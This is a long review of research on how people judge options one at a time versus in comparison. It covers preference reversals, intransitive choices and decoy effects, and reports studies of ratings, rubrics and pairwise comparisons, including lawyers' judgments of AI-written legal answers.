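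People who judge one option at a time can even prefer something that is plainly worse. In Hsee (1998), one group priced a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware, and another priced a set with the same 24 pieces plus 7 more intact ones and 9 broken ones. People priced the smaller set higher when they saw only one set, and the larger set higher when they saw both. Likewise, they priced 7 ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup higher than 8 ounces in a cup too big for it, but only when they saw one serving at a time. Hsee and colleagues apply the same idea to a study of how much people would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds, in which separate groups offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

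### Choices that go in circles

Comparing two options makes their differences easier to see, but people may use one kind of difference in one pair and ignore it in the next. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), students compared five bets in pairs. The first bet offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later bet added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The chances appeared as shaded parts of a disc, which made neighbouring bets look almost equally likely to win.

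One student took the larger prize 75 to 85% of the time when choosing between neighbouring bets. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply along the chain, so this student should have taken the $5.00 bet over the $4.00 bet more than 99% of the time, but he did so only 15% of the time. Another student said he had chosen the bigger prize when the chances were nearly the same and the better chance when they were far apart. Each choice is sensible, but together they form a cycle. When Tversky asked whether his choices might be intransitive, the student said he didn't think so.

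Tversky wanted to show that such cycles can happen, not to measure how often they do. He invited 18 students to a first session and kept the 8 who leaned towards the pattern. Each then judged every pair 20 times over five weeks, and Tversky concluded that five had cycles beyond what chance would produce. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne pointed out that his statistical test was not valid for this kind of hypothesis. With a corrected test, only one of the five still had cycles beyond chance.

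Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) raised a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They describe an adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of three places, A, B or C, but teaches in a different building each day. On Monday the order from nearest to farthest is A, B, C; on Wednesday it is B, C, A; and on Friday it is C, A, B. Over many weeks, the adviser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. These totals form a cycle even though the adviser has a consistent order every day.

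Changing preferences cannot explain every pattern, though. Suppose someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time. Both rankings must then hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, a consistent person also ranks A above C. Choosing A over C only 70% of the time would therefore be inconsistent, even though the person still chooses A more often than C. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this stricter test to 107 sets of choices by groups of people, many from studies designed to find cycles. Only four sets showed statistically significant violations, about as many as false positives alone would produce.

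Evidence from individuals gives less support for consistency. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. For about a quarter of the participants in the replications, earlier analyses had found strong evidence against a consistent order of preference, even one that could change over time. Ranyard and colleagues also found that for about a fifth of all participants, a model in which people weigh the gap in prizes against the gap in chances fitted better than the rule Tversky's student described. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found that few people follow any rule of that type. A minority of people do seem to choose in cycles when the options encourage it. When Tversky widened the gaps between the chances, the number of students who showed his pattern fell from 13 of 36 to 6.

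### How a third option can change the choice

Adding an option that hardly anyone wants can change how people choose between the others. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) offered people a choice between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516, and 14% took the riskier bet. Another group could also choose a 23% chance of winning $507, which has both lower odds and a smaller prize than the $516 bet. With this decoy available, 28% took the $516 bet. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. It conflicts with Luce's axiom, under which adding an option never increases the share of people who choose another.

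One explanation is that the decoy makes a trade-off look like a bargain. Suppose one car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, and another gets 35 and costs $35,000. The second car costs $1,000 more for each extra mile per gallon. That may seem cheap next to a decoy that gets 36 and costs $42,000, since one more mile per gallon then costs another $7,000.

This explanation requires numbers, and the attraction effect may depend on them too. When Frederick and colleagues showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, the decoy made no difference: 24% took the $516 bet without it and 26% with it. They also ran 19 studies with options such as fruit, films, hotel rooms and drinks, and found no attraction effect in any of them. Adding a watered-down grape drink to a choice between grape and cherry even seemed to put people off grape, whose share fell from 53% to 39%. In *More Evidence Challenging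 the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the effect and succeeded 11 times.

In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 2,293 people on six products and clearly found the effect. Its strength varied with the order of the options and with whether people saw numbers or bar graphs. Even a bar graph shows each attribute as an exact amount, so this result doesn't contradict the failures to find the effect with fruit and drinks. The effect also requires people to be undecided. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote the psychologists who discovered it as saying that a decoy does little when someone already has a clear preference.

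The attraction effect therefore probably matters little when people rank essays or songs, and more when they choose from tables of specifications. Asking about only two items prevents a third item on the same screen from influencing the choice.

### Do people have preferences before anyone asks?

In standard economic theory, people already have a value for each option, and they express it by choosing or pricing. The latent scores of Thurstone and of Bradley and Terry rest on a similar assumption, with noise added. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that anyone who infers values from bids or choices should be suspicious of the result, because the inferred values change with the question. Many psychologists go further and argue that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked, using whatever the question makes easy to use. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 paper later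 became a chapter of the book *The Construction of Preference*.

The experiments support this thesis best for unfamiliar things and close calls. Hsee's students had no idea what a typical music dictionary contained, and Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately made their bets almost equal in value. Decoys don't easily change a clear preference, and the order of the CD players stayed the same once people knew the range. None of this suggests that rewording a question will make someone who hates liver prefer it. But when a person has no settled view, neither a rating nor a comparison can uncover one, and repeating the question may only show that they construct the same answer each time.

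### When comparing corrects a judgment and when it inflates a difference

Some reversals look like mistakes that people correct once they can compare. Anyone who wants ice cream should prefer 8 ounces to 7, but people got this right only when they saw both servings. For this reason, Hsee and colleagues think it is usually better to see options together. They also cite experiments in which students rated polished lecturers who taught little above duller ones who covered the subject in depth. The education researcher Herbert Marsh suggested that students lack a standard for how much a lecture should cover, and predicted that they would notice the difference if they compared the lecturers.

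But comparing options can also make people care about a difference that will never matter to them. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two loudspeakers at the same price, one handsome and one ugly but with slightly better sound. In the shop, a buyer can switch between them, hear the difference and take home the ugly one. At home there is nothing to compare it with, so the buyer no longer notices the better sound but sees the ugly box every day. This is a thought experiment, but the CD players may be a real case. Most people probably couldn't hear the difference between 0.003% and 0.01% distortion. If so, both the comparison and the information about the range led students to pay for something they would never notice.

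A difference that people can't detect in a single item still matters if it affects the person who ends up with the item, even if they never learn the cause. Someone who owns only the smaller dictionary may never think of it as small, but will still fail to find some words in it. The loudspeaker's extra quality has no such consequence.

Comparing two options is more likely to improve judgments of reference books, job applicants' experience or the number of lives a programme would save. It is more likely to mislead when people buy something for the experience of using it, such as a loudspeaker, piano or television, and the options differ by less than they would notice in use. Comparing chatbot answers can do either. It may reveal a wrong date, which would harm a reader who saw only one answer and had no reason to doubt it, but it may also favour an answer for a slightly warmer opening sentence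 that would make no difference to that reader.

Other reversals come from a conflict between values, and in those cases neither answer is necessarily a mistake. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White asked people to judge ways of settling a dispute with a neighbour. When people saw two settlements together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Someone who cares only about money should trust the comparison, but someone who would resent the neighbour's extra $200 for years may have good reason to trust the rating.

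## Annotators given the same items to rate and to compare

Other researchers have asked people to rate and to compare the same circles, faces, paintings, web pages or words. Unlike most options in choice experiments, some of these items have correct answers, so the researchers can count mistakes.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each task, paid them 20 cents each and assigned them at random to rate or to compare. Raters answered each question with a number, such as a person's age or the share of a box that a circle filled. The others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer.

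To count errors the same way for both groups, Shah and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons. If a worker guessed that one person was 34 and the next was 41, that counted as judging the second person older. Two equal guesses counted as half an error. In five tasks, "error" means the share of answers that were wrong. Advertising taglines and image search results have no correct scores, so in those tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other. The times are medians for a whole task.

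| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Time, comparing | Time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of a tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
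| Relevance of an image to a search | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, but the gap was larger than four percentage points only for circles and piano notes. With about 50 workers in each group, the two-point gaps for spelling and taglines could easily be chance. In either format, workers did little better at spelling than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time. Comparing may have helped so much with circles and so little with spelling because a second circle gives people something to measure the first one against, while a second paragraph doesn't help them find the mistakes in the first.

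An earlier paper on the same experiments, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), gives different figures for some tasks. In that version, comparing was slightly better than rating for taglines (29% against 31%) and far better for distances (17% against 46%). Because the figures change this much between versions, a gap of two or three points deserves little weight.

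Comparing items took less time than rating them in all seven tasks, but workers may have saved time mainly by answering fewer questions, not by answering each one faster. If each item appeared in only one pair, comparing required half as many answers as rating. The times fit this explanation fairly well, since comparing took between 44% and 60% as long as rating in every task except taglines, where it took 73%.

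### Why ratings don't have to contain more information

A rating can take many more values than a comparison, and anyone who has the ratings can sort them to find the winner of every pair. The data processing inequality is a theorem that no calculation on a set of data can add information about what the data measure. It therefore seems that a researcher can never learn more from comparisons than from ratings.

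The theorem is correct, but it covers only comparisons calculated from the ratings. A person who looks at two circles and picks the larger one produces new data with different errors. If people compared circles by estimating each area and picking the larger estimate, workers who compared should have made about as many errors as those who rated, but they made about a third as many. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare in this way, which fits the evidence from absolute identification that people judge tones partly by the gaps between them.

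This result means that ratings aren't guaranteed to be at least as good as comparisons, but it doesn't show that comparisons are better. Converting two ratings into a winner discards the size of the gap between them, which may be useful. Shah and colleagues therefore also estimated scores for all the items from five workers' answers at a time, keeping the ratings as numbers.

For piano notes, comparisons gave a smaller average squared error than ratings (0.44 against 0.51) and an order closer to the true one (Kendall's tau of 0.51 against 0.30). For spelling, the squared errors were almost equal (0.36 from comparisons and 0.35 from ratings), but comparisons still gave the better order.

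The result for distances is harder to believe. Comparisons gave a tau of 0.55 and ratings only 0.09, which is close to a random order. Yet individual raters put 80% of pairs in the right order, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.6, and averaging five people's answers should improve on that. A few workers who typed wildly wrong distances might have skewed the averages. But a tau of 0.09 is also about what the 46% error rate in the 2014 paper would produce, so the combined result may not match the later error rate of 20%.

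### Paintings

In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (Checco and Demartini, 2016), 600 online workers each judged ten popular paintings in three ways. They gave each painting one to five stars, gave it any positive whole number (magnitude estimation), and picked the better painting in all 45 possible pairs. A different hundred workers did the tasks in each of the six possible orders. Each worker then saw the three rankings implied by their own answers, unlabeled and in random order, and judged how well each one reflected their preferences.

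Rankings from comparisons scored an average of 4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.89 for star ratings and 3.74 for magnitude estimation. Of the 448 workers with a single favourite, 243 chose the ranking from comparisons, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from magnitude estimation. Workers were more likely to favour the method they had used last, but the ranking from comparisons was the most common favourite in all six orders in which workers used the methods.

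However, the comparisons drew on 45 answers and the other methods on only 10. Each painting appeared in nine pairs, so one careless click did little harm, but nothing corrected a careless star rating. With only five star levels for ten paintings, every star ranking also had to contain ties or break them arbitrarily. Ties can't fully explain the result, because magnitude estimation allows a different number for every painting and did no better than stars. The experiment can't show whether comparisons would still have done better if workers had made only ten, or had rated each painting four or five times.

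Experts also agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 specialists in Chinese painting, in three groups of five, each scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings. On average, the correlation between two specialists' rankings was 0.74 for rankings from comparisons and 0.62 for rankings from ratings.

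The size of this advantage depends on the measure. Kendall's tau was almost the same for the two formats, at 0.55 and 0.53. For each quality, a specialist rated each painting only once but compared it in about 24 pairs. When the ratings were turned into choices on the same pairs, so that each judgment counted separately, kappa was 0.31 for ratings and 0.37 for comparisons. The specialists always rated first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

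### Search results

In *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), six Microsoft employees judged how relevant the top results of three search engines were to 51 queries. They either graded each page on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect" or chose the more relevant of two pages, with no option to call a tie. At least two people judged each query in each format, and nobody judged the same query twice.

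When one assessor preferred one of two pages, another assessor preferred the same page about 76% of the time. Agreement was about 66% for preferences that Carterette and colleagues worked out from the grades. When an assessor gave two pages the same grade, they chose a winner at random.

That choice matters because assessors forced to pick between two pages with equal grades might have agreed more often than chance. Carterette and colleagues found that comparing stayed ahead of grading if assessors would have agreed on up to about 70% of these ties, and that grading was ahead above 80%. Agreement above 80% seems unlikely, since pages with equal grades should be harder to separate than most, and assessors who compared pages agreed on only 76% of choices overall.

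In another version, assessors could also say that they "definitely" preferred a page. When one assessor did so, the other chose the same option only 13 to 25% of the time. People who agree on which item is better may still disagree on what counts as a large difference, and the same kind of miscalibration affects ratings.

Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, ran a similar test with online workers. For each of 12 queries, workers judged 12 pages by giving each page one of three grades, by choosing between two pages, or by choosing between two pages with ties allowed. They then compared the combined answers of at least three workers with the grades of trained judges from TREC, a long-running programme of search evaluations.

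| | Three grades | Choice with ties | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Agreement with trained judges (kappa) | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Consistent sets of three pages | – | 75% | 96% |
| Total cost | $9.36 | $76.80 | $62.10 |

The forced choices matched the trained judges best, but this result also depends on Hui and Berberich's assumption that forced choices would be right on half of the many pairs whose pages the judges had graded equally. On pairs with different grades, workers forced to choose picked the page with the higher grade about 81% of the time. The workers' answers also led Hui and Berberich to about 20 pages that the judges seemed to have graded wrongly.

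The tie option caused two problems here. Workers disagreed mostly about whether two pages were close enough to call a tie, and ties weren't always transitive. When workers called at least two of the three pairs in a set ties, all three were ties only about a third of the time. That needn't be a mistake, because two differences that are too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. But it means that a researcher who knows that A ties with B and B with C still has to ask about A and C.

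### Best–worst scaling

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested best–worst scaling on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Online workers either rated how positive each term was, from −4 to 4, or saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's best–worst score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

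Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected about 64,000 answers in each format. They split these at random into two halves, calculated every term's score from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling could reach 0.95 with 30% as many answers as ratings needed.

The gap was widest for phrases that are harder to judge. For 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best–worst scaling and only 0.17 with ratings. Across all terms, though, scores from the two formats correlated at 0.93, so a project that needs only a rough ranking would get much the same result from either.

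Counting answers favours best–worst scaling, because each best–worst answer involves reading four terms and making two choices. To reach a correlation of 0.95, each half of the data needed ten ratings per term or three best–worst answers per term. Since each best–worst answer covers four terms, workers saw every term 12 times, compared with ten times for ratings. Best–worst scaling therefore didn't reduce reading, but it did take fewer clicks, because three answers take six clicks and ten ratings take ten.

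The split-half test may also overstate how reliable the format is, because both halves used the same sets of four terms. A mildly positive word that happened to appear mostly with negative ones would score too high in both halves, so the two scores would agree even though both were wrong. A stricter test would give each half of the workers different sets.

### Asking the same person again

Most of these experiments measure agreement between people, but in a few, the same person also answered the same question twice. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate 180 terms a second time, between a few minutes and a few days after the first. The rating changed 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points when it did, and changes were more common when more time had passed. They report no matching test for best–worst scaling, so these results don't show whether a person's comparisons change less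 than their ratings.

*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* compared the two formats by having people judge the attractiveness of faces in two sessions. The correlation between a person's scores in the two sessions averaged 0.76 with best–worst scaling and 0.63 with ratings. The group averages from the two formats correlated at 0.98, so the format hardly affected them. It mattered more for measuring one person's taste, as recommender systems try to do.

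Comparing doesn't make everyone more consistent. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, six observers judged the quality of CT scans twice in each format. The measure of consistency was the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when someone repeats their answers exactly. It was higher with comparisons than with ratings for four observers, rising from 0.10 to 0.65 for one of them. It hardly changed for the fifth observer and fell from 0.34 to 0.08 for the sixth. With so few observers and scans, the individual figures are very uncertain. Most scans also received a rating of 3 or 4, so there was little variation to measure.

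### How long one answer takes

In Carterette and colleagues' study, assessors took a median of 2.9 seconds to compare two pages and 6.3 seconds to grade one. But in Hui and Berberich's study, online workers took longer to compare than to grade, averaging 34 seconds and 24 seconds respectively.

Most of this conflict probably comes from reading time. Carterette and colleagues kept the winning page on the screen and replaced only the loser, so assessors usually had one new page to look at, and later often none. Even when a page was new to them, they took only 3.9 seconds. Hui and Berberich timed reading and deciding separately. Their workers took 1.8 seconds to decide when comparing and 2.6 seconds when rating, but they had to read two pages before each comparison.

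The same happens with shorter texts. The eight people in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* took 10.2 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image and 9.5 seconds to compare two images with captions, although comparing involved about twice as much reading. That paper also cites a study of paintings, which people can take in quickly, where a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10 seconds. Comparing therefore saves the most time when items are quick to look at and hard to score.

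### How many answers each item needs

Even if each comparison is faster than a rating, a project may need many more of them, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of items. The blog post *Pairwise comparisons for relevance evaluation*, a reply to Carterette and colleagues, argues that for a large enough set it must therefore be cheaper to go back to ratings and spend the savings on more raters per item.

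That argument assumes people have to compare every pair. They can skip many pairs if their choices are transitive, because earlier answers then settle later pairs. In the study by Carterette and colleagues, assessors' choices were transitive in over 99% of cases. Assessors could also mark a page as "Bad", which removed it from all later comparisons. The table shows the median time per answer multiplied by the number of answers for a query with 15 pages.

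| Method | Answers | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Grade every page | 15 | 95 s |
| Compare every pair | 105 | 301 s |
| Skip pairs that earlier answers settle | about 40 | 115 s |
| Stop once it is clear which search engine is better | about 15 | 43 s |

The method that needs the fewest comparisons shows only which of two search engines ranked the pages better, and it leaves many of the pages unordered. Skipping pairs also removes the repetition that would expose mistakes. If an assessor clicks the wrong page early on, every conclusion drawn from that click is wrong too.

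Hui and Berberich collected all 66 pairs for each query and paid the same amount per page read, so their forced choices cost more than six times as much as their grades. A good sorting method needs at most 30 comparisons to order 12 pages, which would have reduced the cost to about three times that of grading. Workers who compared pages would still have agreed with the trained judges more than workers who graded them, but nobody tested whether collecting three times as many grades per page would have produced the same agreement.

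For the specialists in Chinese painting, a rough calculation is possible. They spent about 7 hours rating and 108 hours comparing. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, predicts the reliability of an average over k raters as

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between two raters. With r = 0.74, five specialists who compare reach a reliability of 0.93. With r = 0.62, five who rate reach 0.89, and nine who rate reach 0.94. So if further specialists agreed with each other as well as these did, four extra raters per painting would have matched the comparisons, and all the rating together would have taken about 13 hours. The specialists may have made more comparisons than they needed, but they would have had to drop nearly nine-tenths of them to finish in that time.

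### How many items to show at once

Showing more items at once settles more pairs per answer, but people have to read and remember them all. Shah and colleagues cite advice to compare no more than seven options, and expect choices to become noisier as the number grows. Four single words are easy to take in, but Hui and Berberich's workers would need more than a minute to read four web pages.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't try to measure how much mental effort a best–worst question takes. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that best–worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories. If that ratio holds for single answers and also applies to rating scales, collecting 30% as many best–worst answers would still take about 1.35 times as long as rating (0.3 × 4.5).

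Han and colleagues wanted to place thousands of product reviews on a scale from negative to positive. They first had workers pick the most positive and most negative of four reviews. Workers then compared the remaining reviews, two at a time, with the current most positive and most negative ones, which split the collection into a high, a middle and a low group. Repeating this within each group gave 27 ordered groups after three rounds. The order broadly followed the reviewers' own star ratings, but Han and colleagues judged the method too expensive for large collections.

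They then looked for a cheaper method that would give a similar order, and chose an ordinary slider. In a test on 100 reviews, slider ratings correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' stars, and a seven-point scale did equally well. Product reviews may suit ratings unusually well, because most reviewers say plainly whether they liked the product.

When annotators spend most of their time reading, a project can also ask for ratings and comparisons together. Someone who has spent half a minute reading two pages needs only a few more seconds to grade them as well as choose between them. *Pairwise Crowd Judgments* (2018) combined the formats in this way, calculating one numerical score per document from workers' preferences between two documents, absolute judgments of relevance and estimates of the ratio between them.

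## Ratings, rubrics and comparisons of AI outputs

Reading a legal memo written by an AI system takes much longer than looking at a photograph or reading a single word, and one memo can be better than another in many ways. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether lawyers judge such work better by comparing outputs or by scoring them with rubrics.

They used 30 tasks that former corporate lawyers had written for Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms. One task was to rewrite a clause in a client's favour, and another was to draft questions for a first interview with a client. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, answered every task at three levels of quality, following instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance.

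Then 51 practising lawyers judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers switched format after every task, so nobody used both formats on the same task. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria. Lawyers also took points off for faults such as invented facts.

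Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task into a single ranking of the three levels and correlated it with the intended order. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The two methods differed much less on single judgments, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Lawyers who compared two answers picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put two answers in the intended order 54.2% of the time, counting equal scores as half right.

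### How pooling widens the gap

About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. This calculation is rough, because Yang and colleagues averaged the rubric scores instead of counting votes, but the pooled results came out close to it:

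| Intended order | Tasks in the right order, comparisons | Tasks in the right order, rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Excellent above good | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Excellent above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

In total, comparisons got 82 of the 90 pairs right and rubrics got 51, while tossing a coin would get 45 on average.

Rank correlation is also a coarse measure when there are only three levels. If no levels tie, it can take only four values: 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, −0.5 if the best level drops to last or the worst rises to first while the other two stay in order, and −1 if the order is reversed. An average of 0.90 would result from 24 tasks in the right order and six with one swap of neighbouring levels.

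The pooled figures matter most to someone who can collect many judgments per task, such as a company building a benchmark. For someone with one lawyer and two drafts, the single-judgment accuracies are more relevant: 66.9% for comparisons and 54.2% for rubrics. Adding more lawyers may not make the rubrics more accurate. Averaging removes individual lawyers' mistakes, but if the criteria don't reward what makes an excellent answer better, the average will still rank the answers wrongly. Even if more lawyers did help, it would take about 300 rubric judgments at 54.2% accuracy to be right as often as a majority of 17 comparisons.

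### Time and length

The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per rubric score. Both formats covered the same three answers, so the amount of new text to read was the same. But at these speeds, comparing all 15 pairs among six answers would take about 29 minutes, slightly longer than scoring all six with the rubric.

The lawyers may have saved some of this time by judging partly by length. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one. They didn't simply pick the longer answer, or they would have been right far more than 66.9% of the time.

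To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter before. The share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues then split the original advantage into a part that comes from length, L, and a part that comes from everything else, Q. They assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed:

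0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length accounts for 0.133 of the original 0.203 advantage over chance, or about 66%. With only 12 lawyers, this share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

The assumption that nothing else changed is also doubtful. A longer answer may cover points that the shorter one missed, and a lawyer who prefers it for that reason isn't making a mistake. In that case, the 66% overstates the effect of length itself, though it could also be an understatement if the new version contained padding that annoyed the lawyers.

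With length balanced out, the model predicts that lawyers would pick the excellent answer 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The rubric figure still includes any advantage rubrics got from length, because the lawyers didn't score the lengthened answers. It is therefore unclear how much of the comparisons' lead over rubrics would remain if all the answers were equally long.

### Why the rubrics did so badly

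Answers of different quality levels got the same number of points on about three-quarters of the criteria. An excellent answer got more points than an intermediate one on 14.1% of criteria and fewer on 10.5%. On a rubric with 12 criteria, the two would tie on about nine on average, and the excellent answer would score higher on 1.7 and lower on 1.3. Such a small difference can easily disappear when the points are added up.

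The criteria may also have been too narrow. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities in Claude's instructions, but most of those matched completeness. A lawyer comparing two answers could notice better judgment or a subtler argument in one but have nowhere to record it on the rubric.

Deductions made little difference when the lawyers graded, but they left almost no difference between the quality levels when an AI model did. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 gave the three levels an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, from intermediate to excellent, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The better answers were longer, so they may have given the grader more to penalise. All eight AI models that Yang and colleagues tested as graders recovered the intended order better by comparing answers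 than by scoring them with rubrics.

With a rubric, unlike a comparison, the lawyer judges one answer at a time and has to follow someone else's list. Yang and colleagues didn't ask for a single overall score, which would have separated these two differences, so their results don't show that lawyers are bad at giving absolute ratings. The researchers point out that rubrics can still help show why an answer fell short, which a preference alone can't do.

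The intended order may also differ from the true order of quality. An experienced lawyer reviewed the method for creating the three levels, and GPT-5.4 picked the higher-level answer in 69 of 100 trials for one pair of neighbouring levels and 67 of 100 for the other. But GPT-5.4 was also comparing answers, so this check may have favoured the same features that people respond to when they compare.

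The most experienced lawyers also agreed least with the intended order. In comparisons, those with at least 20 years of practice picked the answer from the higher level 55.7% of the time, while those with four to seven years did so 74.3% of the time. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance. But if the levels differed mainly in legal quality, more experienced lawyers should have picked the higher-level answer more often.

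### Rating habits, ties and easy pairs

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, specialists in Chinese painting judged the same five qualities by rating and by comparing, so their results isolate the effect of comparison better than the lawyers' results do. Humans made the paintings, but judging several qualities at once is a similar problem for AI outputs.

The specialists' rankings agreed more when they compared paintings (a correlation of 0.74) than when they rated them (0.62). They agreed more with comparisons for 14 of the 15 combinations of quality and type of painting, so the advantage didn't come from one unusual combination.

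The specialists didn't share a common scale, even though they saw reference paintings for the different scores before they started and could look at them again at any time. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. In the comparisons, specialists who called more ties tended to agree less with the rest of their group, so the option to call a tie may have let some of them skip differences that the others could see.

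The study also combined ratings with comparisons. For each quality, the researchers chose up to six paintings whose ratings the specialists had largely agreed on, and fixed their positions on the five-point scale. These few reference paintings were enough for the comparisons to place the others on the same scale. Scores from two statistical models differed by an average of 0.16 points with the reference paintings and 0.28 without them.

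*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* shows how much the choice of pairs can affect such results. Its eight participants rated ten captions, then compared ten pairs of captions of different images and ten pairs of captions of the same image. To measure agreement the same way throughout, the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons and left out pairs that a person had rated equally. Kappa was 0.69 for ratings, 0.85 for comparisons across different images and 0.78 for comparisons within the same image.

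The 0.85 comes from easy pairs, whose reference scores differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale. The captions of the same image differed by only 1.16 points, which is closer to the average gap of about 1.39 points between any two of the ten captions that people rated. The comparison of 0.78 with 0.69 is therefore fairer, and it still favours comparing over rating. But with eight people and ten questions, raw agreement differed by only five percentage points (90% against 85%).

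### Earlier studies: similar rankings and contradictory answers

Earlier, smaller studies had found mixed results. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) studied the hand and arm movements that AI models generate for animated characters as they speak. The 100 participants rated each video from 1 to 5 for how human-like the movements were, and also picked the more human-like of two videos, with an option to call them equal. Everyone judged the same ten pairs in both formats, and the researchers varied which format came first.

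People agreed more when comparing than when rating. For the average answer of 12 people, reliability was 0.77 with comparisons and 0.62 with ratings. For one person's answers, kappa was 0.23 with comparisons and 0.14 with ratings, so one person's answers were unreliable in either format. People took about 25 seconds to compare two videos and 31 seconds to rate both. Comparing may have been faster because people could play both videos at once, which they couldn't do when rating.

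The choice of format hardly affected the practical conclusions. Both ratings and comparisons showed that one of the three AI models produced clearly worse movements than the best one, and that another was only slightly worse. However, the two formats' rankings of individual videos matched only moderately (Kendall's tau of about 0.45). Participants had no clear preference between the formats, with 56% favouring comparisons. Wolfert and colleagues recommend ratings when there are more than three models to test, because the number of pairs grows quickly, or when researchers need to know whether the best model is good in absolute terms.

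In 2023, Bansal and colleagues checked whether the ratings of two answers implied the same result as a direct comparison. They used 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, including the two answers about Age of Empires. Both formats allowed ties, since two answers could get the same rating and people comparing them could choose "equal". The ratings and comparisons contradicted each other for 59% of pairs.

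Most of the disagreements involved a tie. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner, while the two formats favoured different answers in only 14.2%. But both formats produced a winner in only 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of those. Corrected for chance, agreement between the formats was low, with a kappa of only about 0.11.

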